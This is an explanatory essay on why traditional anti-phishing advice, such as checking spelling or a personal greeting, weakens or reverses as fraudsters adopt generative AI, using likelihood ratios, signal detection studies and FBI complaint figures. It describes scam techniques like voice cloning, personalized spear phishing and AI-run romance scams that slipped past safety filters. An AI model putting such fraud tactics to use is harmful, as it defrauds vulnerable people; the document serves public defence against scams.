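# When security advice to the public turns harmful as generative AI spreads

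## What the public is told about scams, and three ways advice can do harm

Public bodies, banks and charities publish advice on how to avoid fraud. Much of it concerns phishing, in which a message impersonates a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or personal data. The message can be an email, a text or a phone call, and it may claim that a bank has noticed a strange payment or that a parcel is waiting for a small delivery fee. The US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had a phishing alert online by February 2005. For much of the time since then, it was reasonable to tell people to look for bad grammar and for messages that did not address them by name, because fraudsters abroad often wrote poor English, and those who sent the same text to a million strangers did not know the recipients' names.

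Generative AI has made those mistakes easy to avoid. Generative AI is software, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, that learns patterns from many examples and then produces new text, images, sound or video on request. It mostly saves fraudsters labor. *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), a public alert from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), describes criminals using these tools to write messages faster, translate them without the usual mistakes, and fill fake social media profiles. It adds that the tools can correct human errors that might otherwise have revealed a fraud.

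AI can also reduce the work of researching a victim. Spear phishing is phishing written for one particular person, using facts about them such as their employer, a recent holiday or a colleague's name. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns on its *Phishing* page that criminals take such facts from social media. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared emails that language models had written from people's public posts with a sample of real phishing emails reported from September 2023 onward. The real emails scored 8.6% on personalization, and the AI-written ones scored between 75% and 92%. The results show how much criminals could personalize emails with these tools, but suggest that most of the criminals behind the real emails had not yet done so.

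A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. According to the FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, a criminal needs only a voice-cloning program and a short audio clip of the person, perhaps from a post online. The victim, usually a parent or grandparent, hears what sounds like a relative who is in trouble and needs money at once. The caller can also fake the number on the screen, as the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Reissues AI Scams Consumer Alert* (2026) points out, so the call may appear to come from the relative's phone.

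### Who gives the advice

Many organizations advise the public about scams, and nobody is in charge of that advice. In the United States, the FTC, the FBI and state attorneys general warn the public directly, as does CISA, the national cyber agency, in *Recognize and Report Phishing*. In Britain, the police run a reporting service, Report Fraud, which also publishes guidance such as *Phishing*. The NCSC collects suspicious messages from the public (more than 48 million reports by November 2025) and has scam websites taken down. Banks such as Halifax advise their own customers, and the banking trade body UK Finance leads a national campaign, Take Five to Stop Fraud, whose *About Us* page sums it up as "Stop, Challenge, and Protect". Charities write for the people they serve, as Age UK does for older people, and consumer groups, employers and colleges write their own advice.

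Advice about scams has an audience of almost everyone. Consumer Reports and two partner organizations found that cyberattacks and scams had targeted nine in ten Americans and that 17% of consumers had lost money, according to CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam*. Slightly wrong advice therefore reaches many people, often from several publishers they have good reason to trust.

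### Recognition advice and procedure advice

Most of what these publishers recommend falls under one of two headings.

Recognition advice is advice to judge whether a message, voice or image is genuine by examining it. Halifax suggests its customers look for spelling and grammar errors. The FBI suggests listening closely to a caller's tone and choice of words to tell a real relative from a cloned voice.

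Procedure advice sets a fixed step for people to follow, however genuine a message seems. The FTC recommends contacting a company through a phone number or website the recipient already knows is real, never through the details in the email. The FBI recommends that families agree on a secret word and ask for it when someone calls in distress.

Recognition checks and procedures differ in who controls the evidence. A recognition check relies on the message, which the criminal wrote. Fraudsters can read the published list of warning signs and remove them from their messages one at a time. In computer security terms, the checks that people have learned become part of the attack surface, the points at which an attacker can act on a system or a person. A procedure such as calling back on the number printed on a bank card relies on something the criminal did not write and usually cannot change. Procedures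 do fail, sometimes badly, but better prose or a better voice clone is not enough to defeat them.

In practice publishers mix recognition advice with procedure advice, and the order matters. Report Fraud gives a checklist of things to look for and then tells readers, mainly those who have seen something that feels wrong, to contact the organization directly. Somebody who works through the checklist and finds nothing wrong may never make that call. This looks like procedure advice, but the procedure starts only if the reader has already recognized a problem. In its advice on family emergencies, the FTC sets no such condition. It tells people not to trust the voice, even if it sounds like the relative, and to call back on a number they know.

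### Three harms

In an invented example, a criminal breaks into Tom's email account, reads his public posts and clones his voice from a holiday video. The criminal then poses as Tom in an email to his aunt, Jean Whitcombe, a retired teacher.

> Dear Auntie Jean,
>
> Porto is glorious and the new knee is coping with the hills. Could I ask for some help? The balance on the apartment, £640, is due by Friday, and my card has stopped working out here. If you could pay the owner directly, I will settle up with you when I am home on the 14th. The account details are in the voice message attached, so you can hear that it's me.
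>
> Give Biscuit an extra walk from me.
>
> Love, Tom

The email is spelled perfectly, greets Jean by name, comes from the right address, and gets the details about the knee operation and the dog right. It sounds like Tom. It doesn't ask her to click a link or give a password, and Friday is three days away, so she isn't being rushed. The only sign of a scam left is the request for money, which the criminal can't remove because the scam depends on it. Jean could settle the matter in a minute by phoning Tom on the number she has always used. Replying to the email would not help, since the criminal would answer. Whether she phones depends partly on what she has learned to look for, and the advice can fail her in three ways.

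**Wasted attention.** Jean has read that scams contain mistakes, so she checks the email twice for them. This takes a minute and some care that she could have spent on the request itself. The harm is small for one email but larger for someone who gets fifty a day and has ten signs to remember. It arises whenever advice tells people to look for something that is rarely there any more. In a mild case, *How to spot an email scam*, from the consumer group Which?, acknowledges that scammers are getting better at avoiding poor spelling, but does so under a heading that still asks readers to check for it.

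**False reassurance** is trusting a scam because it passed a recommended check. Jean finds no mistakes, hears Tom's voice and pays. She might have done better with no advice, since a vague unease about sending £640 to a stranger could have made her pick up the phone.

People naturally infer "no mistakes suggests it's real" from "mistakes suggest a scam", as she did, but the second can be almost worthless as evidence even when the first is true. Readers often make this inference themselves, but sometimes the publisher makes it for them. *How to spot an email phishing scam*, a page from the British college CTK, advises that trustworthy companies will use the reader's name. A missing name is a warning sign, a feature that is supposed to suggest a scam. The page turns the name into a reassuring sign, a feature that is supposed to suggest a genuine message, but any criminal who has the name can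 include it.

The old warning to look for spelling mistakes can still be useful. Age UK describes a message offering older people a "Health Kiit" in the charity's name, and the advice helped anyone who deleted it because of the extra letter. But the same advice can mislead someone who receives a scam with no mistakes. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many scams still contain mistakes, and on what people do when they find none.

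**A reversed sign.** A sign is reversed when a feature that the advice treats as reassuring turns up more often in scams than in genuine messages. Its likelihood ratio (how common it is among scams divided by how common it is among genuine messages) is then above one. For that to happen, criminals have to use the feature more than honest senders do, not just as much. Suppose that Tom's real emails are two lines long, with no greeting and no capital letters. Then well-written paragraphs and a thoughtful mention of the dog should worry Jean, and advice that counts them in the email's favor makes her more likely to fall for the scam.

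Reversal is the hardest of the three harms to demonstrate outside an invented example, because someone has to count the sign in genuine messages as well as in scams, and banks and relatives do not publish samples of their messages. Wasted attention can be shown from scams alone, since looking for a sign is mostly wasted effort if few scams contain it. False reassurance can be shown from how people behave after a check finds nothing wrong.

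The three harms also need different remedies. If a line of advice only wastes attention, the publisher can delete it. Deletion does much less about false reassurance, because people who learned the check years ago will keep using it, so someone has to tell them that a clean result is no evidence of safety. A sign that has reversed needs a correction, but a public correction gives criminals the chance to adjust again.

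### What the FBI counted in 2025

The best-known figures on the scale of scams come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime to the FBI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the year's 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of its $20.9 billion in losses. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million.

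| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Losses in all complaints of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,648.6 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,046.6 million |
| Tech or customer support fraud | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,134.7 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929.3 million |
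| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | $215.8 million |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money lost. Business email compromise, in the second row, tricks a company or individual into wiring funds, often by impersonating an executive or supplier. Victims reported only a little over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, the kind that includes the cloned grandchild's voice featured in so many warnings. The shares are approximate because the FBI's full breakdown by type of crime adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

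None of these figures measures how often criminals used AI. The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint refers to artificial intelligence. A complaint would count if the victim recognized a faked video of a celebrity, guessed afterward that a chatbot wrote the messages, or put money into a worthless "AI trading robot" that a person invented and sold without any help from AI. But it would not count if the victim read a flawless email and never wondered who wrote it, and there will be more such victims as imitations improve. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the actual amount of AI-assisted fraud.

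Press accounts have not always described the $632 million accurately. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* called it confirmed AI-assisted fraud, though nobody had confirmed this. Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, was more careful and wrote of complaints that "mentioned AI".

The FBI believes the gap between that $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams altogether shows that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be so, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers had used no AI. Deciding between the two explanations would take evidence from the criminals' side, such as seized computers or the records of AI companies. The data also cannot show a trend yet, since 2025 was the first year the FBI recorded the label.

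Thousands of people a year now mention AI in complaints about how they lost money, and the largest sums go to investment fraud, which can run for months and through many conversations. The complaints are least informative about phishing, the most common type of crime in the 2025 data. Of the 191,561 phishing complaints, 803 mentioned AI, fewer than one in 200. A typical phishing victim sees one short message, and a well-written one looks the same and passes a check for spelling mistakes whether a chatbot or a fluent human wrote it.

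## How a warning sign carries information, and how it reverses

A spelling mistake is evidence of a scam only if scams contain spelling mistakes more often than genuine messages do, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more often. If 60% of scams and 5% of genuine messages contain mistakes, the ratio is 60 ÷ 5, or 12.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns that ratio into a probability. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A message with a 10% chance of being a scam has odds of 1 to 9.

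*odds of a scam after seeing the feature = odds before × likelihood ratio*

A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the message is a scam. A ratio below 1 lowers them, so the feature is evidence that the message is genuine. If the ratio is exactly 1, the odds don't change and the reader learns nothing from the feature, however suspicious it looks.

The starting odds matter too. With a ratio of 12, a mistake raises the chance of a scam from 10% to 57%. In an inbox where 1% of messages are scams, the same mistake raises the chance to 11%.

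### A worked example

In this invented example, someone receives 1,000 messages, 100 of which are scams. Spelling mistakes appear in 45 of the 900 honest messages (5%) and in 60 of the 100 scams. Scams therefore make up 57% of the 105 messages with mistakes and 4.5% of the 895 without, so checking the spelling is a good habit for this person.

Then the fraudsters start using AI, and only 3 of their 100 messages contain mistakes. Of the 48 messages that now contain mistakes, 3 are scams, about 6%. Of the 952 without mistakes, 97 are scams, about 10%. The likelihood ratio of a mistake has dropped from 12 to 0.6, so the warning sign has reversed, and a mistake now makes a message less likely to be a scam. The table also shows two intermediate cases.

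| Scams with mistakes | Likelihood ratio of a mistake | Chance that a message with mistakes is a scam | Chance that a clean message is a scam | Scams accepted by someone who trusts every clean message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 57% | 4.5% | 40 of 100 |
| 30% | 6 | 40% | 7.6% | 70 of 100 |
| 5% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 95 of 100 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 6% | 10.2% | 97 of 100 |

Most of the harm occurs before the reversal. Someone who trusts every clean message accepts 55 more scams by the time the ratio reaches 1, and only two more after that. In the 30% row, this person already accepts 70 scams instead of 40, even though a message with mistakes is still four times as likely as the average message to be a scam. A publisher who checked only whether mistakes still suggest a scam would find that they do, and might not change the page.

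The last column depends only on the fraudsters' habits. Suppose honest senders also start using AI, and the share of their messages with mistakes falls from 5% to 1%. The ratio for a mistake rises from 0.6 to 3, so the sign is no longer reversed, but anyone who trusts clean messages still accepts 97 scams.

### What a clean message is worth

"Errors mean danger" and "no errors mean safety" have separate likelihood ratios. The ratio for a message without errors is the share of scams without errors divided by the share of genuine messages without errors. At the start of the example, it was 40 ÷ 95, or 0.42, compared with 12 for a message with errors. If one ratio is above 1, the other must be below 1, but it may be only slightly below.

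Suppose that blunders as blatant as the "Health Kiit" in the scam that Age UK described occur in 2% of scams and 0.1% of genuine messages. If a message has a 10% chance of being a scam, finding such a blunder multiplies the odds by 20 and raises that chance to 69%, while finding none lowers it only to 9.8%. Passing any check multiplies the odds of a scam by at least the share of scams that pass it, so a pass is good evidence of safety only if most scams fail.

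Ordinary conversation encourages people to infer safety from a lack of errors. Somebody who hears "if it rains, the match is off" will turn up on a dry day, although the speaker never promised a match. Linguists call this tendency to hear "if" as "if and only if" conditional perfection. Readers of a list of warning signs must also decide what to do with a message that shows none of them, and unless the list covers that case, the obvious choice is to carry on as normal.

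The inference also used to be sound. In the first row of the table, a clean message was less than half as likely as the average message to be a scam, so anyone who learned from experience would have become less wary of clean messages. People lose this habit slowly, because someone who pays a small fake delivery fee may never find out that it was a scam.

Several passed checks reassure people more than one, but the ratios for each sign can be multiplied only if the signs vary independently. In that case, three reassuring signs, each with a ratio of 0.42, would cut a 10% chance of a scam to under 1%. When a fraudster uses one tool to supply the grammar, the polite tone and the personal detail, the second and third signs add little to the first.

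### When a sign reverses

For a sign to reverse, fraudsters have to outdo honest senders, so features that honest senders rarely bother with are the most likely to reverse. Enough fraudsters also have to change how they write. Suppose that fraudsters make mistakes in 60% of their messages without AI and 3% with it. Their overall rate drops below honest senders' 5% only when AI writes more than 96% of scams. It falls to 30%, the row with 70 accepted scams, when AI writes just over half.

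Personal detail could reverse sooner. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports personalization scores of 8.6% for reported phishing emails and 75% to 92% for AI-written ones. If we treat these scores as shares of emails and assume, purely for illustration, that half of genuine emails contain similar detail, personal detail would suggest a scam once AI wrote somewhere between 50% and 62% of phishing in that style. This threshold depends heavily on the figure for genuine email. The study also notes that fraudsters may have used AI for some of the reported emails, so the 8.6% is not a clean measure of human-written phishing.

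Filtering also changes the ratio, because readers see only the messages that get through. Suppose a spam filter stops 90% of the scams with mistakes but only half of those without. Of the original 60 scams with mistakes and 40 without, 6 and 20 reach the reader, so only 23% of the scams that arrive contain mistakes. Mistakes have become a weaker warning sign, even though the fraudsters' writing hasn't changed.

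A careful fraudster would prevent the reversal by making mistakes as often as honest writers do. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, describes messages that have no obvious errors but keep subtle imperfections to seem authentic. If fraudsters do this well, readers can't use the presence or absence of mistakes to identify fraud. Reversal is therefore more likely when fraudsters accept whatever polished text the tool gives them, and it may not last once readers learn to distrust polished writing.

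### What a sign costs to fake

*Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) collects the fraud tips that banks and phone companies commonly give in Kenya. The tips warn of typos and grammar mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links, and requests for private information such as a PIN. Criminals can use the same tips to make their messages more convincing. They can have a chatbot fix the grammar, set the sender's name to that of a bank, and buy a full-length web address for a few dollars. The request for a PIN is harder to remove, since a criminal who wants the PIN must ask for it at some point, though asking for a transfer instead might work. Criminals who have never seen the tips can arrive at the same changes by keeping whatever wording brings in money.

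A sign stays useful if it is much harder for a fraudster to fake than for an honest sender to produce. Economists call this a costly signal. Fluent English was a weak one for years, because a British bank could produce it for free while a gang working in a second language had to pay a translator. AI has removed most of that difference. Personal detail was a better signal because someone had to research each victim, but *SoK* reports that AI tools can generate personalized phishing 96% faster than people write it. If that means 96% less time, an hour's work now takes about two and a half minutes. The padlock in a web browser, which people once took for a sign of an honest website, similarly lost its value when certificates became free.

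To fake a conversation with the bank on the number printed on a customer's card, a criminal would have to divert the bank's phone line or swap the card, while the real bank only has to answer. A family's secret word is similarly easy for the family to give but hard for a stranger to learn. A criminal could still defeat either sign, and will spend more to rob a larger account, so a sign that is good enough for a £30 delivery fee may not be enough for a house deposit.

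Criminals and honest people both ask for money, so a request for payment may have only a modest likelihood ratio. Better writing will not reduce that ratio, because criminals still have to ask for the money.

### Skill and suspicion

Likelihood ratios describe messages, and researchers use signal detection theory to describe how people judge them. The theory measures a person's sensitivity (how well they tell scams from genuine messages) separately from their response bias (how readily they call any message a scam). The separation is needed because someone who calls every message a scam will catch every scam, even if they can't tell scams from genuine messages.

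The calculation starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of scams that a person calls scams, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine messages that the person calls scams. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives the usual formulas for sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", and for response bias, written c:

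*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person does no better than guessing. A positive c means the person is reluctant to call things scams, and a negative c means they are eager to.

Here are two invented campaigns aimed at the same reader, who again receives 100 scams and 900 genuine messages.

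| | Scams called scams | Genuine messages called scams | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any campaign | 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After a campaign that only raises suspicion | 80 | 216 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| After a campaign that improves discrimination | 80 | 90 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The organizers of both campaigns could truthfully say that people now catch 80% of scams instead of 60%. But after the first campaign, the reader also rejects 126 more genuine messages and is no better at telling them from scams.

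The same arithmetic applies to someone who calls a message a scam whenever it contains a mistake, and never otherwise. In the worked example, this person starts with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.9. Once the fraudsters use AI, the hit rate falls to 3% and d′ falls to −0.2, which means the person does worse than they would by tossing a coin.

*Better beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) describes two experiments that applied this theory to phishing, with 250 people in all. After seeing a cartoon about how to spot phishing, participants read 40 emails addressed to an invented office worker. For each email they said whether it was phishing, what they would do with it and how confident they were. They were consistently overconfident about the phishing emails. One email was an attention check that asked readers to answer that it was *not* phishing.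 So many people found this suspicious and called it phishing that the researchers dropped the check.

Scores on such a test may not predict safety at home very well. The 98 people in the second experiment had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, found no relation between how well these people detected phishing and whether their computers had encountered malicious software or websites. The 2019 analysis did find that people whose confidence better tracked whether they were right were less likely to have malicious files. Knowing when one is unsure may therefore matter more than scoring well, though this is a single result from a small sample.

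### Campaigns that raise suspicion of everything

Kubilay and colleagues tested the Kenyan tips on 1,000 people. Each person judged twelve text messages, eight of them scams and four genuine. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half read the tips, which took a little over a minute on average. They then caught more scams but also rejected more genuine messages. They became more confident, but the share of messages they judged correctly did not significantly improve. Because two thirds of the messages were scams, simply being more suspicious of every message would tend to raise that share, so the lack of improvement is stronger evidence against the tips than it would be in a balanced test.

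Some groups did get better with the tips, namely more educated people and experienced users of digital finance. The researchers had also chosen messages that were hard to classify, so the tips might help more with obvious scams. People also seemed to misjudge genuine messages more often when these contained a feature mentioned in the tips. A bank that sends its customers shortened links undermines its own advice, because it raises the share of genuine messages with that feature and so lowers the likelihood ratio toward 1.

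People who had just read the tips also caught more of the scams that contained none of the listed features. This counts against the idea of false reassurance, in which a list of warning signs makes people trust whatever is not on it. The tips seem to have made people more suspicious in general. But people took the test minutes after the warning, and suspicion can fade. *ShieldUp!* (2025), a trial with 3,000 people in India, found that both a training game and ordinary awareness material made people more skeptical of genuine offers, and that this effect had worn off 21 days later. If readers remember the list for longer than they stay suspicious, false reassurance could still appear later. Testing this would require bringing people back after some weeks and showing them scams with none of the listed features.

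*ShieldUp!* also shows that teaching can do more than frighten people. After 21 days, players of the game were still better at identifying scams but their extra skepticism about genuine offers had gone, as would be expected if they had become better at telling the two apart.

In other studies, training made people more suspicious without making them better at telling real from fake. Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people online phishing quizzes in which between a quarter and all of the items were phishing pages. The number of pages people labeled as phishing was unrelated to the actual number. After reading standard anti-phishing material, they labeled many more pages as phishing, again regardless of the actual number. The study was small, but misinformation research has found the same problem with larger samples. *Re-examining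 the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) discusses a popular game that teaches players to recognize the tricks behind fake news. An earlier reanalysis of data on the game had found that players became more skeptical of news in general without getting better at separating true from false, in all but two cases. One of the exceptions was a study in India. When Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, and swapped the headlines used before and after the game for half of them, the improvement disappeared.

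People also differ in how suspicious they are without any campaign to influence them. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, which tracked people's eyes as they looked for phishing emails, participants had fairly similar d′ scores but very different response biases. Those who scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge caught more phishing, though their d′ was not significantly better. Two readers can also interpret the same feature in opposite ways. Urgency is a standard warning sign, but it made some emails more convincing to participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), who explained their reactions to AI-written spear phishing. Of the comments that said urgency made an email more or less convincing, 52.4% said more. One participant was impressed by a "very professional appearance" and "sense of urgency" in an email from the company's IT team.

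More suspicion may still be worthwhile. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, simulated different kinds of training and found a greater net benefit from making people more cautious than from making them better at telling messages apart. The most vulnerable users in their model were poor at both. In the invented campaign above, raising suspicion stopped 20 more scams but caused 126 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed scam does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. It plainly does when £640 is at stake and a false alarm leads only to a phone call.

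The trade-off gets worse as scams become rarer. If 10 messages in 1,000 were scams instead of 100, the same campaign would stop two more scams and cause about 139 more false alarms, or roughly 70 for each extra scam stopped. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the suspicious person does next. Someone who phones the bank about a genuine fraud alert loses a few minutes, while someone who deletes it may lose the money the bank was trying to protect.

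## Advice to check spelling and grammar

Publishers who tell people to look for mistakes often explain why scams contain them. The Isle of Man government's cyber security office, OCSIA, says that scammers often work from abroad, where the police can't easily reach them, and write English as a second language. It suggests asking, "would PayPal send you an email with three spelling mistakes?" CISA's *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks* adds that reputable institutions have staff who proofread what they send to customers. If both points hold, mistakes are common in scams and rare in genuine messages, so they have a high likelihood ratio.

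Some mistakes also came from carelessness. A gang that sends one template to a million people has little reason to fix its mistakes while enough people still pay. Which? found capital letters and full stops in random places in an email impersonating HMRC, the UK tax authority. These errors look more like the result of haste than of poor English. Older translation tools such as Google Translate were often too literal to get the grammar and tone right, according to Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025).

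### Herley's filter

Many people have heard another explanation, that scammers write bad emails on purpose to put off clever readers. It goes back to *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), by Herley, a researcher at Microsoft. The paper examines the scam in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. On a website that catalogs these emails, 51% of them mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned another West African country, although "Nigeria" had become a byword for fraud. A scammer who is already lying about the fortune could just as easily claim to be in Switzerland.

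Herley's answer depends on the cost of wasted effort. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each person who replies needs a long correspondence, and many of them will become suspicious and drop out before paying. These people are the scammer's false positives. Suppose that each person who pays brings a net gain of G, each person who doesn't costs C in wasted work, and a fraction d of people would pay. Pursuing everyone is then profitable only if

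*d > C ÷ (G + C)*

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer can profit from pursuing everyone only if a success is worth more than 99 times what a failure costs. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, and more so when victims are rarer. In one of Herley's illustrations, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who will pay. If one person in ten would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing about 25% of the population, which catches 82% of the victims. If one in a hundred would pay, the most profitable share to pursue is 1.6%, which catches only 34%. The scammer gives up the rest because finding them would cost more than they would bring in.

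Scammers cannot tell in advance which recipients are gullible, so they have to use the email to screen them. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone who would have dropped out later. Herley accepts that a more plausible email would attract more replies and more eventual victims, but argues that it would make less money.

Herley's argument relies on a model and on counts of what scammers send. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no data on which emails succeed. Ridiculous emails may come from beginners who can't do any better, while a few scammers with better stories may make most of the money. Both explanations are consistent with the large number of "Nigerian prince" emails people receive.

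Herley also never claims that scammers add spelling mistakes as a filter. His paper is about far-fetched stories, and he even credits the scammers with mastering a language that is foreign to most of them. Other people have extended the argument to spelling, including a reader who commented on Kopriva's *Are typos still relevant as an indicator of phishing?* (2023), a post for the security training organization SANS. This extension is weaker than the original argument because a typo puts off careful readers, who aren't necessarily the people who would refuse to pay. Much phishing also involves no conversation, because the victim clicks a link and types a password into a fake website. Extra clicks create almost no work for the criminal, so there is little reason to discourage anyone.

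### When software answers the replies

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) applied Herley's argument to chatbots. They argued that the labor of persuading people who reply had limited scams, and that language models would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, which would lower Herley's C.

In a hypothetical example, a scammer can send either an outlandish email or a plausible one, and gains $2,000 from each person who pays.

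| First email | Replies | People who pay | Profit if a failed conversation costs $20 | Profit if it costs 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlandish | 100 | 10 | $18,200 | $19,982 |
| Plausible | 10,000 | 30 | –$139,400 | $58,006 |

In this example, the plausible email leads to heavy losses when people write the replies, but earns almost three times as much as the outlandish one when software writes them. The plausible email becomes the more profitable of the two once a failed conversation costs less than about $4.

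The trade publication Dark Reading asked whether generative AI would help these scammers at all, if they want their emails to look like obvious scams. By Herley's reasoning, it would help them most after the first email, by reducing the effort of replying. If replying took little effort, scammers would no longer have a reason to make the first email obvious. Wasting their time with fake victims, a defense that Herley favored, would also become less effective.

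*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance scams in which workers, many of them trafficked, spend weeks building intimacy by text before steering the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders and compared AI agents with human operators in a blinded test involving long conversations. They concluded that software might be able to run such scams from start to finish. Popular safety filters detected none of the scam dialogues.

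AI should make these mistakes rarer, whichever explanation of them is right. Scammers with poor English can now use it to write well, and those who wrote badly to save labor no longer need to.

### What the FBI and the NCSC concluded

Britain's NCSC warned that AI could remove telltale errors almost a year before the FBI's 2024 alert did. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, judged that generative AI could already produce convincing messages and documents without the translation, spelling and grammar mistakes that often give phishing away. The NCSC expected this use of AI to grow over the next two years and to help the least skilled criminals most, presumably the ones whose mistakes readers had learned to spot. It also predicted that everyone would struggle to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine, however much they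 knew about security. In a later assessment, covering the period to 2027, the NCSC said attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI to trick people into giving them access to systems.

These are expert judgments, and neither agency published a count of mistakes to support them. The change may be greatest in languages other than English. Rachel Tobac, who attacks companies with their permission to test their defenses, told Axios that a client in Iceland now worries about phishing. The client had never worried about it before, because only about 350,000 people speak Icelandic comfortably.

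### How much phishing AI writes

Nobody can tell for certain whether a person or a chatbot wrote a particular email, but *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many malicious emails were AI-generated overall. The researchers ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda, an email security company, had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. Any flagged email from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was almost certainly a false alarm, so the researchers could measure how often each detector mistook human writing for AI. They also tested the detectors on emails they had generated with AI.

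The study's most precise detector suggests that AI wrote at least 51% of the spam in April 2025, but only 14% of the emails used for business email compromise. Both figures cover only emails that Barracuda caught. Spam also includes a lot of unwanted advertising, so the 51% is not an estimate of how much phishing AI wrote.

Such estimates are uncertain because they depend on how many AI-written emails the detector catches. For example, a hypothetical detector flags 2% of human-written emails, 80% of AI-written ones and 41% of this month's emails. The share written by AI is then (41 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 50%. But if criminals use a newer model and the detector catches only 60% of their AI-written emails, the same 41% implies a share of 67%. Researchers can measure the false alarm rate on old emails, but they have no archive that would let them measure how many AI-written emails the detector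 misses.

Other percentages are harder to interpret. *SoK* cites an industry report that 82.6% of phishing emails "showed signs of AI use", but doesn't explain what counted as a sign, which could be anything from one polished sentence to a whole message written by a chatbot. The same passage links phishing involving language models to more than $10.3 million in losses in 2025, which matches the FBI's total for phishing complaints that merely mentioned AI. It also contrasts click rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Those rates match an experiment with 101 people, *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), in which the 12% came from a control group and emails by human experts also reached 54%. Such figures are useful leads, but readers should check what the original source counted before relying on them.

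AI-written scams seem to contain fewer mistakes than human-written ones. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more or less urgent. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails and have kept their old strategies.

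Evidence about scam texts is less direct. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared a collection from 2011 with one from 2024 and concluded that the style had become more professional, with fewer odd abbreviations and capitals. It based this conclusion on a measure of how unpredictable the characters in a message are, which fell only from 4.69 to 4.64. The newer texts also came from a different source and were much more likely to contain web links, and these differences alone could affect the measure.

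Judging the advice requires knowing how often scams and genuine messages contain mistakes today. Neither rate can be inferred from the share of messages written with AI, because people can write flawless scams without it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) collected 3.8 million reported phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, but its research questions concern their themes, requests, impersonation and attachments, not their grammar. Someone could check a random sample of these emails for mistakes and do the same with genuine emails from another source.

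Better grammar may not make a scam much more persuasive, either. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 people, personalized emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, whether a person or a language model had written the generic ones. So the two kinds of generic email must have performed about equally well. But the human-written ones may have had few mistakes, so this is weak evidence about the effect of typos.

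### Old and new advice side by side

CISA has published both the old advice and the new. Its page *Recognize and Report Phishing*, online in June 2025, says that poor grammar and misspellings "used to be" a common sign, that some emails will now be perfect because of AI, and that readers should look for other signs. Under "Related Content" it recommends *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, the page with the argument about proofreaders. In April 2025 the recommended page still listed poor grammar and misspellings as indicators of phishing and did not mention AI.

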